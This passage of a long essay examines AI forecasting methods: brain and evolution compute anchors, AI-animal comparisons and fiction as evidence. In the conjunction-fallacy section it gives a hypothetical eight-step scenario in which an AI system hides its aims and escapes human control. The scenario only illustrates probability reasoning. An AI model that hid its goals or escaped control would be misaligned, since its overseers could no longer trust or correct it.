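Karnofsky accepts many of the criticisms. He thinks it almost certain that nobody will build transformative AI by the brute-force route in Cotra's calculation. But if that route would work, somebody will probably have taken it or found a cheaper one by the time anyone can afford it. The cost of a wasteful method can therefore limit how late transformative AI is likely to arrive, even if nobody uses that method. It could still arrive later, because a developer who can afford the computation may lack data or a good training process.

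In about 2021, Karnofsky used this reasoning to put the chance of transformative AI at at least 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and two-thirds by 2100. He would be "mildly surprised" if it hadn't arrived by 2060, which to him would normally mean a probability of 60% to 65%, but he lowered that to about 50% because he thinks bold claims carry a burden of proof.

The two men disagree most about whether the expensive route works at all. Yudkowsky suspected that the exact GPT design, enlarged to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Karnofsky thought that something close to that design would probably succeed, given decades of further innovation. Models have since gone far beyond GPT-4, but developers also added training with rewards and long reasoning before each answer, so nobody ran the experiment Yudkowsky described. The results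 support Karnofsky's view that methods close to those of 2020 could go much further, but they don't yet show that such methods reach human level.

Yudkowsky's own guesses about technique illustrate how hard it is to forecast knowledge. He gave mixture-of-experts as an example of an improvement that could upset Cotra's numbers, but he didn't expect it to lead anywhere. Mistral Large 3 and other leading models now use that design.

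Karnofsky also responds to the comparison with the brain's power use of 20 watts. He would take a forecast based on energy seriously if AI improved steadily as it used more energy, if its energy use were only now approaching the brain's, and if no better measure were available. He thinks computation meets these conditions, and that more energy would help mainly by allowing more computation. This is a good reply to the claim that comparisons of energy and computation are equally useless. But it supports only the view that more computation helps, and gives no reason to expect human abilities when AI matches the brain's computation.

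He even defends Moravec, whose forecast he gives as 2010 to 2020. He argues that if AGI arrived in 2030, a 1988 forecast of 2010 would be 20 years too early, but still more useful than the common view that nobody needed to think about AGI. This is a fair defence of making rough forecasts, but it gives little support to the inference from hardware, since Moravec was wrong about the date, which hardware was supposed to determine.

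### Smooth progress since 2020

In Astral Codex Ten's retrospective, Scott Alexander checks the dispute against the record up to 2026. He had understood Yudkowsky to predict a paradigm shift too large to count as better algorithms, like the one that made aeroplanes possible in 1920 but not in 1900. He finds that no such shift has happened and that progress has mostly followed measurable trends. He sees only two changes in these trends. Training runs began to grow faster around 2010, and time horizons began to lengthen faster around 2024, when models started to use extra computation while answering. He considers the 2024 change important but too small to be a new paradigm.

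This record fills part of the gap in the original argument. Developers have turned more effective compute into more ability for several years, so we no longer have to assume that they can. But a forecaster who trusts this trend can extend it from what AI does today, without any figure for the brain. The brain figure has also been a poor threshold, as Grok 4 showed. And Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress, which is part of what Yudkowsky had said nobody could graph.

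In the dialogue, the imagined Open Philanthropy reasonably objects that if the biological estimate is uninformative, Yudkowsky can't also know that it gives too late a date. He concedes that the objection is partly fair and separates the two claims. He says that we can learn very little about the date from biology, and that he expects AI sooner for other reasons. (Alexander's earlier review, *Biological Anchors*, mentions that Yudkowsky once gave even odds on 2030, not entirely seriously.) Alexander summarises those reasons as the view that either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would find something better long before 2050. Alexander thinks deep learning has succeeded quickly, though he is judging before anyone has built AGI.

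### Sufficient and necessary computation

A brain estimate gives an amount of computation that is enough for a machine to do what a brain does, if the machine has the right algorithm. It isn't the minimum needed. By the central estimate, a person who takes five seconds to add 16,986 and 11,398 uses about 5 × 10^15 operations, while a calculator needs a single addition.

Yudkowsky gives several reasons why general intelligence, too, could need less computation in a machine than in a brain. Neurons typically fire at most about 200 times a second, so anything a brain recognises at a glance takes no more than about 100 steps in a row. A chip can do billions of steps in a row, which can save a great deal of work. For example, a computer can find a name in an alphabetical list of a million with about 20 comparisons, by repeatedly checking the middle name and discarding half the list. A device with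 time for only one step would have to make a million comparisons at once. It is also easier for a precise circuit to imitate a noisy one than the reverse.

He adds that the brain's computation uses about half a million times more energy than the thermodynamic minimum. A commenter under Karnofsky's reply disputes these claims about biological inefficiency. Even if the figure is right, it measures the energy used per operation, not the number of operations a mind needs. All these arguments are also about what a very skilled designer could do. Karnofsky wouldn't bet on AI software becoming more than 100 times as efficient as the brain in the coming decades.

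A machine could also need more computation than a brain does, because its designers may know only wasteful methods. Present systems use less computation than brains in some respects and more in others. One conversation with a large model uses about a two-hundredth of the central estimate for the brain, while training such a model can take hundreds of lifetimes' worth of brain computation. A machine may therefore match the brain's abilities with less computation, or fail to match them even with more.

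### What evolution's success can show

If engineers had no better idea, they could in principle copy evolution, so its total computation looks like a safe upper limit. Shulman and Bostrom calculated what repeating it would take. They assumed 10^25 neurons alive at any time, counting all animals, and a billion years of evolution. With a very simple simulation at 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron, finishing within one year would need:

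10^25 × 10^3 × 10^9 = 10^37 FLOP/s

Over a year that comes to about 3 × 10^44 FLOP, about 3,000 times Cotra's figure for evolution. Their full range runs from 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s, depending on how detailed the simulation is, though the low end works out to about 10^34 from the inputs they list. They thought engineers could cut the compute needed by many orders of magnitude by selecting directly for intelligence, but had no good way to estimate whether the cut would be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

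A more basic problem is that intelligence may have evolved on Earth by luck. Even if it evolved on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, every intelligent observer would still live on a planet where it had evolved, just as they would if it evolved on nearly all of them. This is an observation selection effect. The expected computation needed to produce intelligence is the computation for one attempt divided by the chance of success. If one attempt takes 10^41 FLOP and works one time in ten, the expected total is 10^42 FLOP. If it works one time in 10^1000, the total is 10^1041 FLOP, which is too large to be a useful upper limit.

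How to reason about this is unsettled. Shulman and Bostrom use an example in which God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers who exist. Their existence is then no evidence about the coin, but waking in room 7 makes heads 100 times as likely as tails, because everyone is in a room numbered 10 or lower after heads and only 1% are after tails. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, their existence makes tails 100 times as likely as heads, because tails produces 100 times as many people, and waking in room 7 brings the odds back to even.

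The Self-Indication Assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be far more observers like us. Many people find it hard to accept so strong a conclusion from so little evidence. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, the fact that humans evolved is no evidence either way, so we have to look for evidence that luck can't explain.

The timing of evolution is one such clue. Suppose intelligence required n hard steps, each normally taking longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing all of them by a given time grows as that time to the power n. Earth has used about 80% of its habitable period, so among planets that complete all the steps while habitable, the share that finish this early is roughly 0.8^n. That is 51% for three steps, 21% for seven and about 1% for twenty. Evolution therefore probably involved few hard steps, and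 very likely no more than one since the human and chimpanzee lineages split. But timing can't show how hard each step was, because on planets that succeeded, a nearly impossible step takes no longer on average than a moderately hard one.

Octopuses, crows and elephants provide separate evidence, since each developed complex learning and tool use independently of humans. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, treats such cases as unbiased evidence. Shulman and Bostrom are more careful, because all these animals inherited neurons from a common ancestor, so neurons themselves could have evolved by luck, and because the animals' kind of intelligence may not extend to the human kind. They conclude that selection effects weaken the evolutionary argument but "do not cripple" it, especially if the hard parts of AI design correspond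 to what evolved after the first nervous systems.

*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* argues that counting only neurons may leave out most of evolution's computation, because natural selection acted on whole organisms in their surroundings. The essay counts atoms instead and arrives at 10^70 operations. Its inputs multiply to 10^60 (10^28 atoms per person, 10^10 people, a factor of 10^6 for other life and the environment, and 10^16 seconds), which is still 10^19 times Cotra's figure. Shulman and Bostrom think a perfect copy of nature is unlikely to be the best setting for evolving intelligence, and according to the essay, AI developers will probably never come near its limit. Evolution's total is therefore not a guaranteed upper limit, but it is a plausible one if a simplified simulation would be enough and Earth wasn't extraordinarily lucky.

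### Human level is not a stopping point

If a machine with as much computation as a brain did match a person's abilities, it would be AGI, but estimates of the brain's computation wouldn't show how far it was from superintelligence. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that AI will ever be merely at human level in every field, because software already exceeds people in many of them. A system that has caught up with people in its weakest areas will probably be far ahead in others.

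Ten times the computation could run ten copies of such a system, one copy ten times as fast, or perhaps a larger network that produces better ideas. An estimate of the brain's computation doesn't show how much better those ideas would be. The inventor Ray Kurzweil nevertheless predicted in 2001 that a $1,000 computer would equal one brain in 2023 and ten billion brains in 2049. Yudkowsky recalls asking him why hardware would keep improving along the same curve once machines could think thousands of times faster than the humans who had designed it. Kurzweil answered that faster research by AI was what would keep it on the curve.

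Such counts establish little about ability. Google DeepMind's threshold for superintelligence is more than 200,000 person-years of expert work within one year. If matching the brain's computation meant matching its ability, a cluster of 200,000 H100 chips, which equals 200,000 brains in computation at the central estimate, would already be at that threshold.

### Where the comparison still helps

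The comparison is a good answer to the claim that computers can never be fast enough for human-level AI. Even the high estimate of 10^17 FLOP/s is about the peak speed of 100 H100s. Someone who still believed the claim would have to argue that a mind depends on far more of the brain's activity than the estimates cover, perhaps on the movement of every signalling molecule. Yudkowsky considers that absurd, though he allows that slower chemical changes inside neurons might matter. The comparison addresses only the speed needed to run a mind, not memory or training.

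Comparing a computer's compute with the brain's can also give reason for doubt, as it did for Moravec in the 1970s. He couldn't prove that McCarthy's computers were too slow, because a machine may need less computation than a brain uses. But they fell so far short of the brain that it was unwise to assume theory alone would be enough. AI later advanced through both new methods and vastly more computing power.

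In forecasting, comparing AI with the brain is most useful for making assumptions explicit. When a forecaster states an estimate of the brain's compute, a training requirement and a growth rate, others can change one number and see how far the predicted date moves. The easiest flaw to spot is often a missing premise linking the comparison to ability. The argument that AGI is due because chips have matched the brain lacks this premise, and so does the argument that AGI is far away because models have fewer parameters than the brain has synapses.

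Finding a flaw in such a forecast doesn't make a later date more likely. Alexander criticises people who noticed that Cotra's model was uncertain and concluded that they had nothing to worry about. The model turned out to be wrong, but its date now looks too late.

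## Comparing AI systems with animals

On 5 February 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release, Yann LeCun wrote that house cats have "way more common sense and understanding of the world" than any large language model (LLM). In the same post, reprinted in Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024), he said AI was nowhere near the level of cats and dogs, which he predicted it would have to reach before the human level. He set aside the models' skill with language, so he wasn't claiming that a cat can do more than a chatbot.

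A year later he added an argument from size. He gave a cat's brain 800 million neurons with 2,000 synapses each:

800 × 10^6 × 2,000 = 1.6 × 10^12 synapses

By unofficial accounts, GPT-4 consisted of eight models with 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in all. LeCun concluded that the largest models were about as big as a cat's brain but not as smart as a cat, so they must be missing "something conceptually big".

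This argument treats a parameter as equal to a synapse. If one synapse is equivalent to many parameters, GPT-4 was far smaller than a cat's brain, and the models might lack only size. So comparing the two counts can't show that a concept is missing. LeCun's observations about the behaviour of cats and chatbots don't depend on that comparison.

Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research* summarises a Wall Street Journal interview from October 2024, in which Yann LeCun listed four things that cats have and AI lacks: an internal model of the physical world, lasting memory, the ability to plan and at least some ability to reason. Two years later, some of these claims hold up better than others. It is hard to argue that a system that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis can't reason. Agents also plan software work that takes people many hours, though LeCun mainly has physical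 action in mind. He is partly right about memory, because deployed models keep notes but don't store individual lessons in their weights. His claim that AI lacks an internal model of the physical world is the strongest of the four.

The Financial Express article *Why AI Godfather, Yann LeCun, is making a billion-dollar gamble* (2026) quotes LeCun as still saying that AI lacks "the general common sense of a cat". He had left Meta by then, and his new company had raised $1.03 billion to build an alternative to language models, so he has a financial interest in the claim. Nobody seems to have tested a cat and a current AI system on the same tasks.

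### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec described the underlying pattern in *Mind Children* (1988). Computers could already play draughts or do intelligence tests about as well as an adult, but nobody could give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. This became known as Moravec's paradox, the observation that a task's difficulty for machines can be the reverse of its difficulty for people. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes most people several minutes and a computer almost no time. But engineers have worked for decades on getting machines to pick a sock out of a pile of toys, which a toddler does without effort.

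Moravec explained this by evolution. Animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and those that did it badly left fewer descendants, so our brains now do both very well without our noticing. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, and we find it difficult because we are not very good at it, so a machine doesn't need to be very good to match us.

Another explanation, which fits language models better, is that some skills have much more training data than others. People have written down a great deal of law, mathematics and code, but hardly anyone has recorded the forces on their fingertips while folding a shirt. On this account, robots lag because they lack training data, and they could improve quickly once somebody collects it. Both explanations could be true, but Moravec's gives more reason to expect robots to take a long time to catch up.

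The paradox is a pattern in memorable examples, and no one has established it as a law. Some tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as sorting ten names, and some are hard for both, such as forecasting a war, but people don't cite these when they discuss the paradox. The examples also change. Recognising faces used to be a standard example of something only people and animals did well, but phones now do it routinely. The paradox is therefore a good reason not to infer physical skill from mathematical skill, or the lack of one from the lack of the other, but we can't use it to predict which skills machines will fail to acquire.

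### Whether neuron counts rank minds

Brain mass is not a reliable scale for comparing machines with animals. It is a poor guide to how capable an animal's mind is, because the size and packing of neurons differ greatly between species. Sperm whales have the largest brains of any animal, at about 8 kilograms. An African elephant's brain weighs nearly 5 kilograms, a person's about 1.4 kilograms and a raven's about 14 grams.

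Most of the figures below come from a method that the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues use to count neurons. They dissolve brain tissue into a uniform suspension, stain the cell nuclei and count a sample. The cortex is the outer layer of a mammal's brain, and the comparable structure in birds is the pallium.

| Animal | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex or pallium | Something it can do |
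|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 86 billion | 16 billion | Language, mathematics, science |
| African elephant | 257 billion | 5.6 billion | Use its trunk for both delicate and heavy work |
| Long-finned pilot whale | No agreed count | 37 billion (disputed) | Live in lasting family groups and dive deep for squid |
| Raven | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion | Keep a tool for use the next day |
| Cat | 1.2 billion | 250 million | Hunt by stalking and ambush |
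| Honeybee | 1 million | No cortex | Learn to match a sample |

An elephant's brain has three times as many neurons as a person's, but about 98% of them are in the cerebellum, perhaps because of the trunk. People have far more neurons in the cortex than elephants do, and Herculano-Houzel considers the cortical count the better guide to cognitive ability. By that measure the pilot whale ranks first, with more than twice the human number. However, the whale figure comes from a different method, in which researchers count cells in thin slices and scale up, and she has argued that whales have far fewer cortical neurons than people. Which species ranks first therefore depends on a measurement that specialists still dispute.

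Ranking animals by neuron count would not have predicted how well ravens do on cognitive tests. In 2020, Simone Pika and colleagues gave eight hand-raised ravens an adapted version of a test battery for apes. By four months of age, the ravens did about as well as chimpanzees and orangutans on most of it, although a raven's pallium has only a fraction of the neurons in an ape's cortex. The sample was small, and the tests may have missed things that apes do better. Honeybees exceed expectations based on neuron count by even more. Zhang's *Learning of Abstract Concepts and Rules by the Honeybee* reviews evidence that their "cognitive" capacities are surprisingly rich for an animal with about one million neurons.

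Counts are of some use for comparing related animals, because their neurons are similar and similarly arranged. The arrangement differs between distant groups, and between animals and machines the units being counted differ too. Since counts can't settle whether an ape ranks above a raven, they can't justify placing a language model at the level of a cat.

### The worm and the fly

Small nervous systems are a cleaner test of how far computing power alone can go. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, about a millimetre long, has 302 neurons in its most common sex. In 1986 John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published its connectome, a map of those neurons and their roughly 7,000 connections. They traced it by hand from electron microscope images of thin slices of the worm.

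Computing power hasn't been the obstacle for a long time. If each neuron takes 10^6 FLOP/s to simulate, the top of the range Joe Carlsmith used for human neurons, all the worm's neurons together would need about 3 × 10^8 FLOP/s. One H100 chip has a peak speed about three million times higher. Yet four decades after the map appeared, nobody seems to have built a simulation that reproduces the worm's full behaviour, including how it learns, feeds, mates and changes its habits when hungry. The best models reproduce parts of it. For example, a simulated worm published by a Chinese team in 2024 had a body and 136 detailed neurons, and it wriggled towards food.

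A wiring diagram leaves out much of what determines behaviour. It doesn't give the strength of each connection, and often doesn't show whether a signal makes the receiving neuron more or less active. If we didn't know the latter for just 20 connections, about a million (2^20) different networks would fit the same diagram. Francesco Randi and colleagues (2023) stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time while recording from the others, and found that the responses often differed from predictions based on the anatomy, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act at a distance, which the diagram omits.

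In 2024, the FlyWire project published a complete map of the adult fruit fly brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues used the map to simulate the brain. They treated every neuron as a simple unit that adds up its inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold, and they estimated the strength of each connection from its number of synapses. When they activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts fired too. Experiments on real flies confirmed many of the simulation's other predictions.

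Another group, led by Janne Lappalainen, used training to fill in what the map left out. They built a network wired like part of the fly's visual system and adjusted the unknown values until it could detect motion. Its simulated neurons then responded much as real ones had in 26 earlier studies. So a connectome can be very informative, especially when researchers also know what a circuit is for. But these models cover feeding, grooming or vision, and they leave out most learning and the effects of hunger or sleep. In 2021 a reader of an essay about bees found it plausible that scientists would emulate a fly's brain at nearly full accuracy in about 20 years.

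The worm shows that a complete map and enough computing power don't supply the knowledge of how a system works. Nobody can simulate a worm, which is a serious problem for forecasts that rely on copying a brain. But we can infer little from this about other routes. It doesn't mean human-level AI must be very far off, as people sometimes conclude, because developers aren't trying to copy an animal. They built language models without a map of any brain, and training found the values of the parameters.

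### Giving AI systems the animals' tests

Animal psychologists have spent a century designing tests for subjects that can't follow instructions. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) adapted these tests because researchers usually test AI on tasks nearly identical to those it trained on. In this simulated laboratory, an agent moves around a square arena, collects green and yellow balls as rewards and avoids red ones. A reward may roll behind a wall, lie at the end of a maze or need pushing out with a block. In a 2019 competition, entrants could train their agents with all the objects but didn't see the 300 test tasks beforehand.

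*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022) compared 52 children aged 6 to 10 with 30 of the competition's agents on 40 of the tasks. Children earned 61% of the available points on average and the agents 34%. Both groups did about equally well at fetching visible rewards and choosing the larger one. Children were clearly better at getting around obstacles and remembering objects that had gone out of sight, and both groups did badly at using tools. The children had twice as long for each task, to allow for slower reactions. But the study also excluded any child or agent that failed two of the four easiest tasks, which removed 24 agents and only seven children.

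A newer learning program didn't do much better. The later paper of the same name, *The Animal-AI Environment*, reports on Dreamer-v3, which learns a model of its surroundings and had done very well at Minecraft. Although it trained on versions of all 300 tasks, which the competitors never saw, it would have come only 25th of 64. An agent with a few hand-written rules would have come 27th.

Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues first gave these tests to language models in 2024, in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro steered the agent by writing short commands such as "turn 90 degrees". They passed some of the easiest tasks and very few of the hard ones, and the children did better than the models throughout. Including a worked example in the prompt made no notable difference overall.

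Part of the gap came from the controls. A model saw one picture after each set of commands, so if it turned fully around, it could miss a reward beside it. It could send at most 30 sets of commands per task and started each task afresh, while the children steered continuously and could learn from one task to the next. The researchers thought that steering might be so hard for the models that it hid what they understood. All three models are more than two years old, so their scores are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

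More recent models have done much better in a simpler setting. *CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) turned nine laboratory tests for rodents, including mazes and a lever that delivers food, into maps made of text characters. Models received the same general instructions for every test and had to discover the goal from rewards. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 86.7% of trials on average, compared with about 78.9% for rodents and 38% for random moves. In a maze that requires visiting four baited arms without repeats, Opus 4.7 had a perfect score, while rodents score about 70% and the best open model scored 10%.

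This doesn't establish that Opus 4.7 is smarter than a rat. Bugaud estimated the rodent figures from published learning curves, and no rodent took his version of the tests. He also showed each model three views of every test and counted the best. He reports that using only the standard view lowers scores by roughly 5 to 15 points. That would put Opus 4.7 between 72% and 82%, so it might fall below the rodents. In the water maze, a rat has to remember where a hidden platform is, but the text map showed the platform as a symbol. A simple route-finding program succeeded every time by heading for the symbol.

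In one test, however, most leading models did worse than rats at learning to leave a compartment before a penalty arrived. They succeeded in 10% to 40% of trials, compared with about 70% for rats. Bugaud suspects the models were too cautious to act early. A smaller open model scored 95%, so the test doesn't rank these systems by general ability.

### Honeybees and image classifiers

Cotra's forecast assumed that brains and artificial networks need roughly similar amounts of computation for similar tasks, and she cited bees as supporting evidence. *how does bee learning compare with machine learning*, by Open Philanthropy intern guicost, checked the assumption by comparing bees with a program that learns to classify images from very few examples.

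The bee results come from *Grouping of visual objects by honeybees* (Zhang, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2004). Each bee entered a small maze, passed a sample picture and then chose among four more pictures. It got sugar water if it landed at the one that matched the sample. For three days of training, the correct picture was identical to the sample. The bees then had to match by category, for example by choosing a new landscape after seeing a different one. They were right about 60% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

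For the machine, guicost picked a network that was right 72.8% of the time among five categories, and estimated that the bees would have managed about 55% with five. The calculation for the bee applies Carlsmith's figures for the computation done by each neuron and synapse to a million neurons and a billion synapses, assumes that a third of the brain works on the task, and allows five seconds per choice:

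- Bee: 4 × 10^9 FLOP/s × 5 seconds = 2 × 10^10 FLOP per image
- Network: about 2 × 10^7 FLOP per image

The bee therefore seems to use a thousand times more computation for a slightly worse result. Putting that ratio into Cotra's model moves her median date from 2050 to 2035, though guicost recommended moving it only to about 2045.

The ratio could be anywhere from about 17 to about 90,000, using the lowest and highest values that guicost took from Carlsmith. That range doesn't account for doubt about the five seconds, which guicost chose somewhat arbitrarily. The comparison also counts only the computation for running the network, not for training it. One commenter objected that the network only classifies, while the bee's brain also judges distance and detects movement, and guessed that a transformative model might need 20 times less computation than a brain rather than 1,000 times less.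 guicost takes the result as mild support for Cotra's approach, since a much larger mismatch would have counted against it. The support is slight, because a test with so much uncertainty could hardly have failed.

Bees still have an advantage that the calculation leaves out. They had learned only to match identical pictures and then applied the rule to categories without further training, whereas developers had trained the network specifically to learn new categories.

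### What makes a comparison fair

Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) base their rules in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* on mistakes made in animal psychology. Researchers once concluded that dogs can't keep track of a hidden object, because dogs failed tests in which someone hid a reward in a container and moved the container behind a screen. But the container had distracted the dogs, and they followed it instead of the reward. They succeeded in other tests.

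A fair comparison gives each subject the task in a form that suits its senses and its means of acting. Language models receive text as tokens, which can split a long number in awkward places, and their arithmetic improves greatly when the format avoids this. Bees gather visual information by flying past a pattern. *Active vision of bees in a simple pattern discrimination task* cites evidence that bumblebees can't tell complex patterns apart when a screen only flashes them briefly. An image classifier receives the whole picture at once, so testing both on flashed pictures would put the bee at an unfair disadvantage.

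A subject's performance in a test can differ from its competence, which is what it is able to do. It may have the ability being tested but fail because of the controls, poor eyesight or lack of interest. The bees in the maze were right only about 60% of the time even when the correct picture was identical to the sample. By guicost's estimate, each picture looked about 20 by 20 pixels to them, so their score at categories probably understates how well they can categorise. Success can also mislead. *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran four models through ten psychology experiments with the same kind of visual interface that people use, and found that a model could finish an experiment without showing the patterns of behaviour that people show.

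The horse Clever Hans is the classic example of how unintended cues can make an animal seem to reason. In the early 1900s he answered arithmetic questions in Berlin by tapping his hoof, and many observers believed he could calculate. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst varied who asked the questions and whether they knew the answers. Hans was right 89% of the time when the questioner knew the answer, but only 6% of the time otherwise. He had been watching for tiny movements that people unknowingly made when he reached the correct number.

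To rule out such explanations, researchers remove the suspected cue and keep the rest of the task the same. The bee researchers moved the rewarded picture around and checked that the bees weren't following a smell. In the Animal-AI comparison, the agents' scores on a simple navigation task changed sharply when only the colours of the walls, floor and ceiling changed, which suggests they had learned something about the colours. Language models need a further check because, unlike animals, they may have read about the experiment. A model that recognises a famous maze from its description can use what psychologists wrote about it.

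People need to be tested as well. Researchers often assume that a task is trivial for humans, but Voudouris, Crosby and their co-authors point out that children don't reliably think of bending a wire into a hook until they are 8 to 10. Adults sometimes avoid a trap even when it obviously can't work. Without a measured human score, researchers may not realize that most people would also fail a test that a machine fails.

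### Why there is no ladder from insect to superintelligence

Evolution isn't a ladder, though many discussions of AI assume one with insects at the bottom, then mice, cats, apes and people, and superintelligence on the next rung. Bees, ravens and cats are not earlier stages of human beings, and their ancestors have been evolving for as long as ours. Each species is good at what its way of life demands. A bee, for example, can find its way back to its hive from kilometres away, which many people couldn't do without a map.

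AI has not followed the order of the rungs, although the ladder and LeCun's prediction about cats and dogs both suggest that it must. Claude contributed to a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for 167 years, while robots still had trouble with household jobs. A machine can be better than people at one thing and worse than a cat at another, and there is no correct way to average the two into a single rung.

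The distance between two animals on a ladder of ability also doesn't show how long AI would take to get from one to the other. A human brain has about 86,000 times as many neurons as a bee's. If AI needed the same increase in effective compute, and effective compute kept growing tenfold a year, the increase would take about five years. The last common ancestor of bees and people lived more than 500 million years ago. Using the first figure as a forecast would mean assuming that ability comes with size, and using the second would mean assuming that engineers are as slow as natural selection.

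Someone who ranks AI and animals on a single scale could therefore underestimate or overestimate AI. If they hear that AI is below a cat, they might assume that superintelligence is still a long way off, even though the missing physical skills could be the last to arrive and AI's other abilities could already be superhuman. They might also see AI outperform the best mathematicians and assume that it can do whatever a cat can. A superintelligence would need to understand the physical world at least as well as people do, but it wouldn't need a cat's hunting skills.

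## Using fiction and imagined scenarios as evidence

Many people first meet advanced AI in a film or novel, and the story can affect their judgement even though they know it is invented. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this mistake generalising from fictional evidence. He introduced the term in a 2003 talk, according to *Generalization from fictional evidence*, and developed it in his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. He wrote that people mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots more than half the time when the subject of advanced AI came up.

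A real event is evidence because the world produced it. An author chooses the events in a story, usually because they make the story better. Bayes' rule shows what difference this makes:

new odds = old odds × P(story exists if the claim is true) ÷ P(story exists if the claim is false)

Writers would probably produce about as many stories of robot revolts whether or not one was coming, so the number of such stories shouldn't change our estimate of the odds of a revolt. A story by an author who knows the subject well may be slightly better evidence, but it would be simpler to ask what the author actually expects.

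Yudkowsky admits to making the mistake himself. In a discussion of whether connecting brains to computers would make people much more intelligent, someone pointed out that the most advanced traveller in Vernor Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was arguing about a person who didn't exist. Vinge may have weakened the character for reasons unrelated to his forecast.

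Yudkowsky observes that people treat the plot of the Terminator films like a historical case from some other planet, and ask whether history will repeat itself. They don't literally believe the films, as nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the story.

A story can also determine which question people discuss. Yudkowsky explains the problem by counting evidence in bits, each of which doubles the odds. Suppose a possibility as specific as the plot of *The Matrix* starts at odds of 1 to 2^100. After 98 bits of evidence the odds are 1 to 4, and five more bits bring them to 8 to 1. Nearly all the evidence is needed just to make the possibility worth considering. Someone who starts by asking whether machines will keep people in capsules is considering that possibility without this evidence.

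### Good-story bias

Nick Bostrom described a related problem, good-story bias, in *Existential Risks* (2002). He asked when his readers had last seen a film in which humankind goes extinct without warning and nobody takes its place. He thought this might be much more probable than heroes fighting off an invasion of robot warriors, but it would be dull to watch. People who get their sense of the future from stories will therefore tend to overestimate how likely exciting outcomes are and underestimate how likely boring ones are.

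The demands of storytelling distort superintelligence more than most subjects. A superintelligent machine would leave the heroes with little to do, so scriptwriters tend to give it a weakness or make it about as clever as a human villain. Many film AIs are closer to AGI in a metal body than to superintelligence. Films also distort peaceful outcomes, because software that improves slightly every month makes a dull story. Knowing about this bias doesn't tell a forecaster how much to correct for it, but it is a good reason to write down some dull possibilities before estimating how likely the exciting ones are.

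### Why details make a story convincing

A forecaster can give a 30% chance that a weapon will be a sword and a 20% chance that it will be a crowbar, but a novelist has to choose one. Each such choice makes the story less likely to come true as written, but often more convincing.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) showed this with a description of Linda, a bright, outspoken woman who had been concerned with discrimination as a student. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it. Judging a combination of events more probable than one of the events alone is called the conjunction fallacy.

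Some of the students may have taken "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist. That doesn't explain the result of another of the experiments, whose participants were 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The average estimates were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for both events. The invasion provided a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine.

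Now take a story about superintelligence with eight steps:

1. Developers find the money and electricity for much larger training runs.
2. AI systems learn to do most AI research.
3. Their research speeds up progress.
4. One company gets far ahead of its rivals.
5. It keeps its best system secret.
6. Governments don't intervene.
7. The system hides what it is trying to do.
8. It escapes human control.

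If each of the story's eight steps has an 80% chance and they are independent, the chance that all of them happen is 0.8^8, or about 17%. But each step sounds likely and seems to lead naturally to the next, so a reader may well feel that the ending is likely too. Adding a ninth step at 80%, such as the secret system running in a desert data centre, makes the scene more vivid but lowers the probability to about 13%.

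The steps in a real scenario are rarely independent. If each step has an 80% chance given that all the earlier ones have happened, multiplying is still correct. But if somebody estimated each step's chance without assuming the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all eight could be anywhere from zero to 80%, depending on how the steps depend on each other.

Multiplying the probabilities of each step can also make an outcome look too unlikely. The 17% applies to this exact story, but a system might escape human control without one company getting far ahead or keeping secrets. Without those two steps, the figure is 26%. If a second, independent route to the same ending also had a 17% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 31%. Splitting an outcome into twenty steps and multiplying their probabilities doesn't show that it is unlikely unless it needs all twenty.

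### Whether fiction changes what people believe

Psychologists have tested whether readers pick up false beliefs from stories. Elizabeth Marsh, Michelle Meade and Henry Roediger (2003) gave people short stories containing facts about the world, some of them wrong, and then tested their general knowledge. Readers repeated some of the errors in their answers, and often thought they had known those answers before the experiment. Markus Appel and Tobias Richter (2007) had 81 people read either a story containing true or false claims or a control story without them. The story influenced beliefs more after two weeks than immediately after reading, perhaps because people remember a claim longer than its source.

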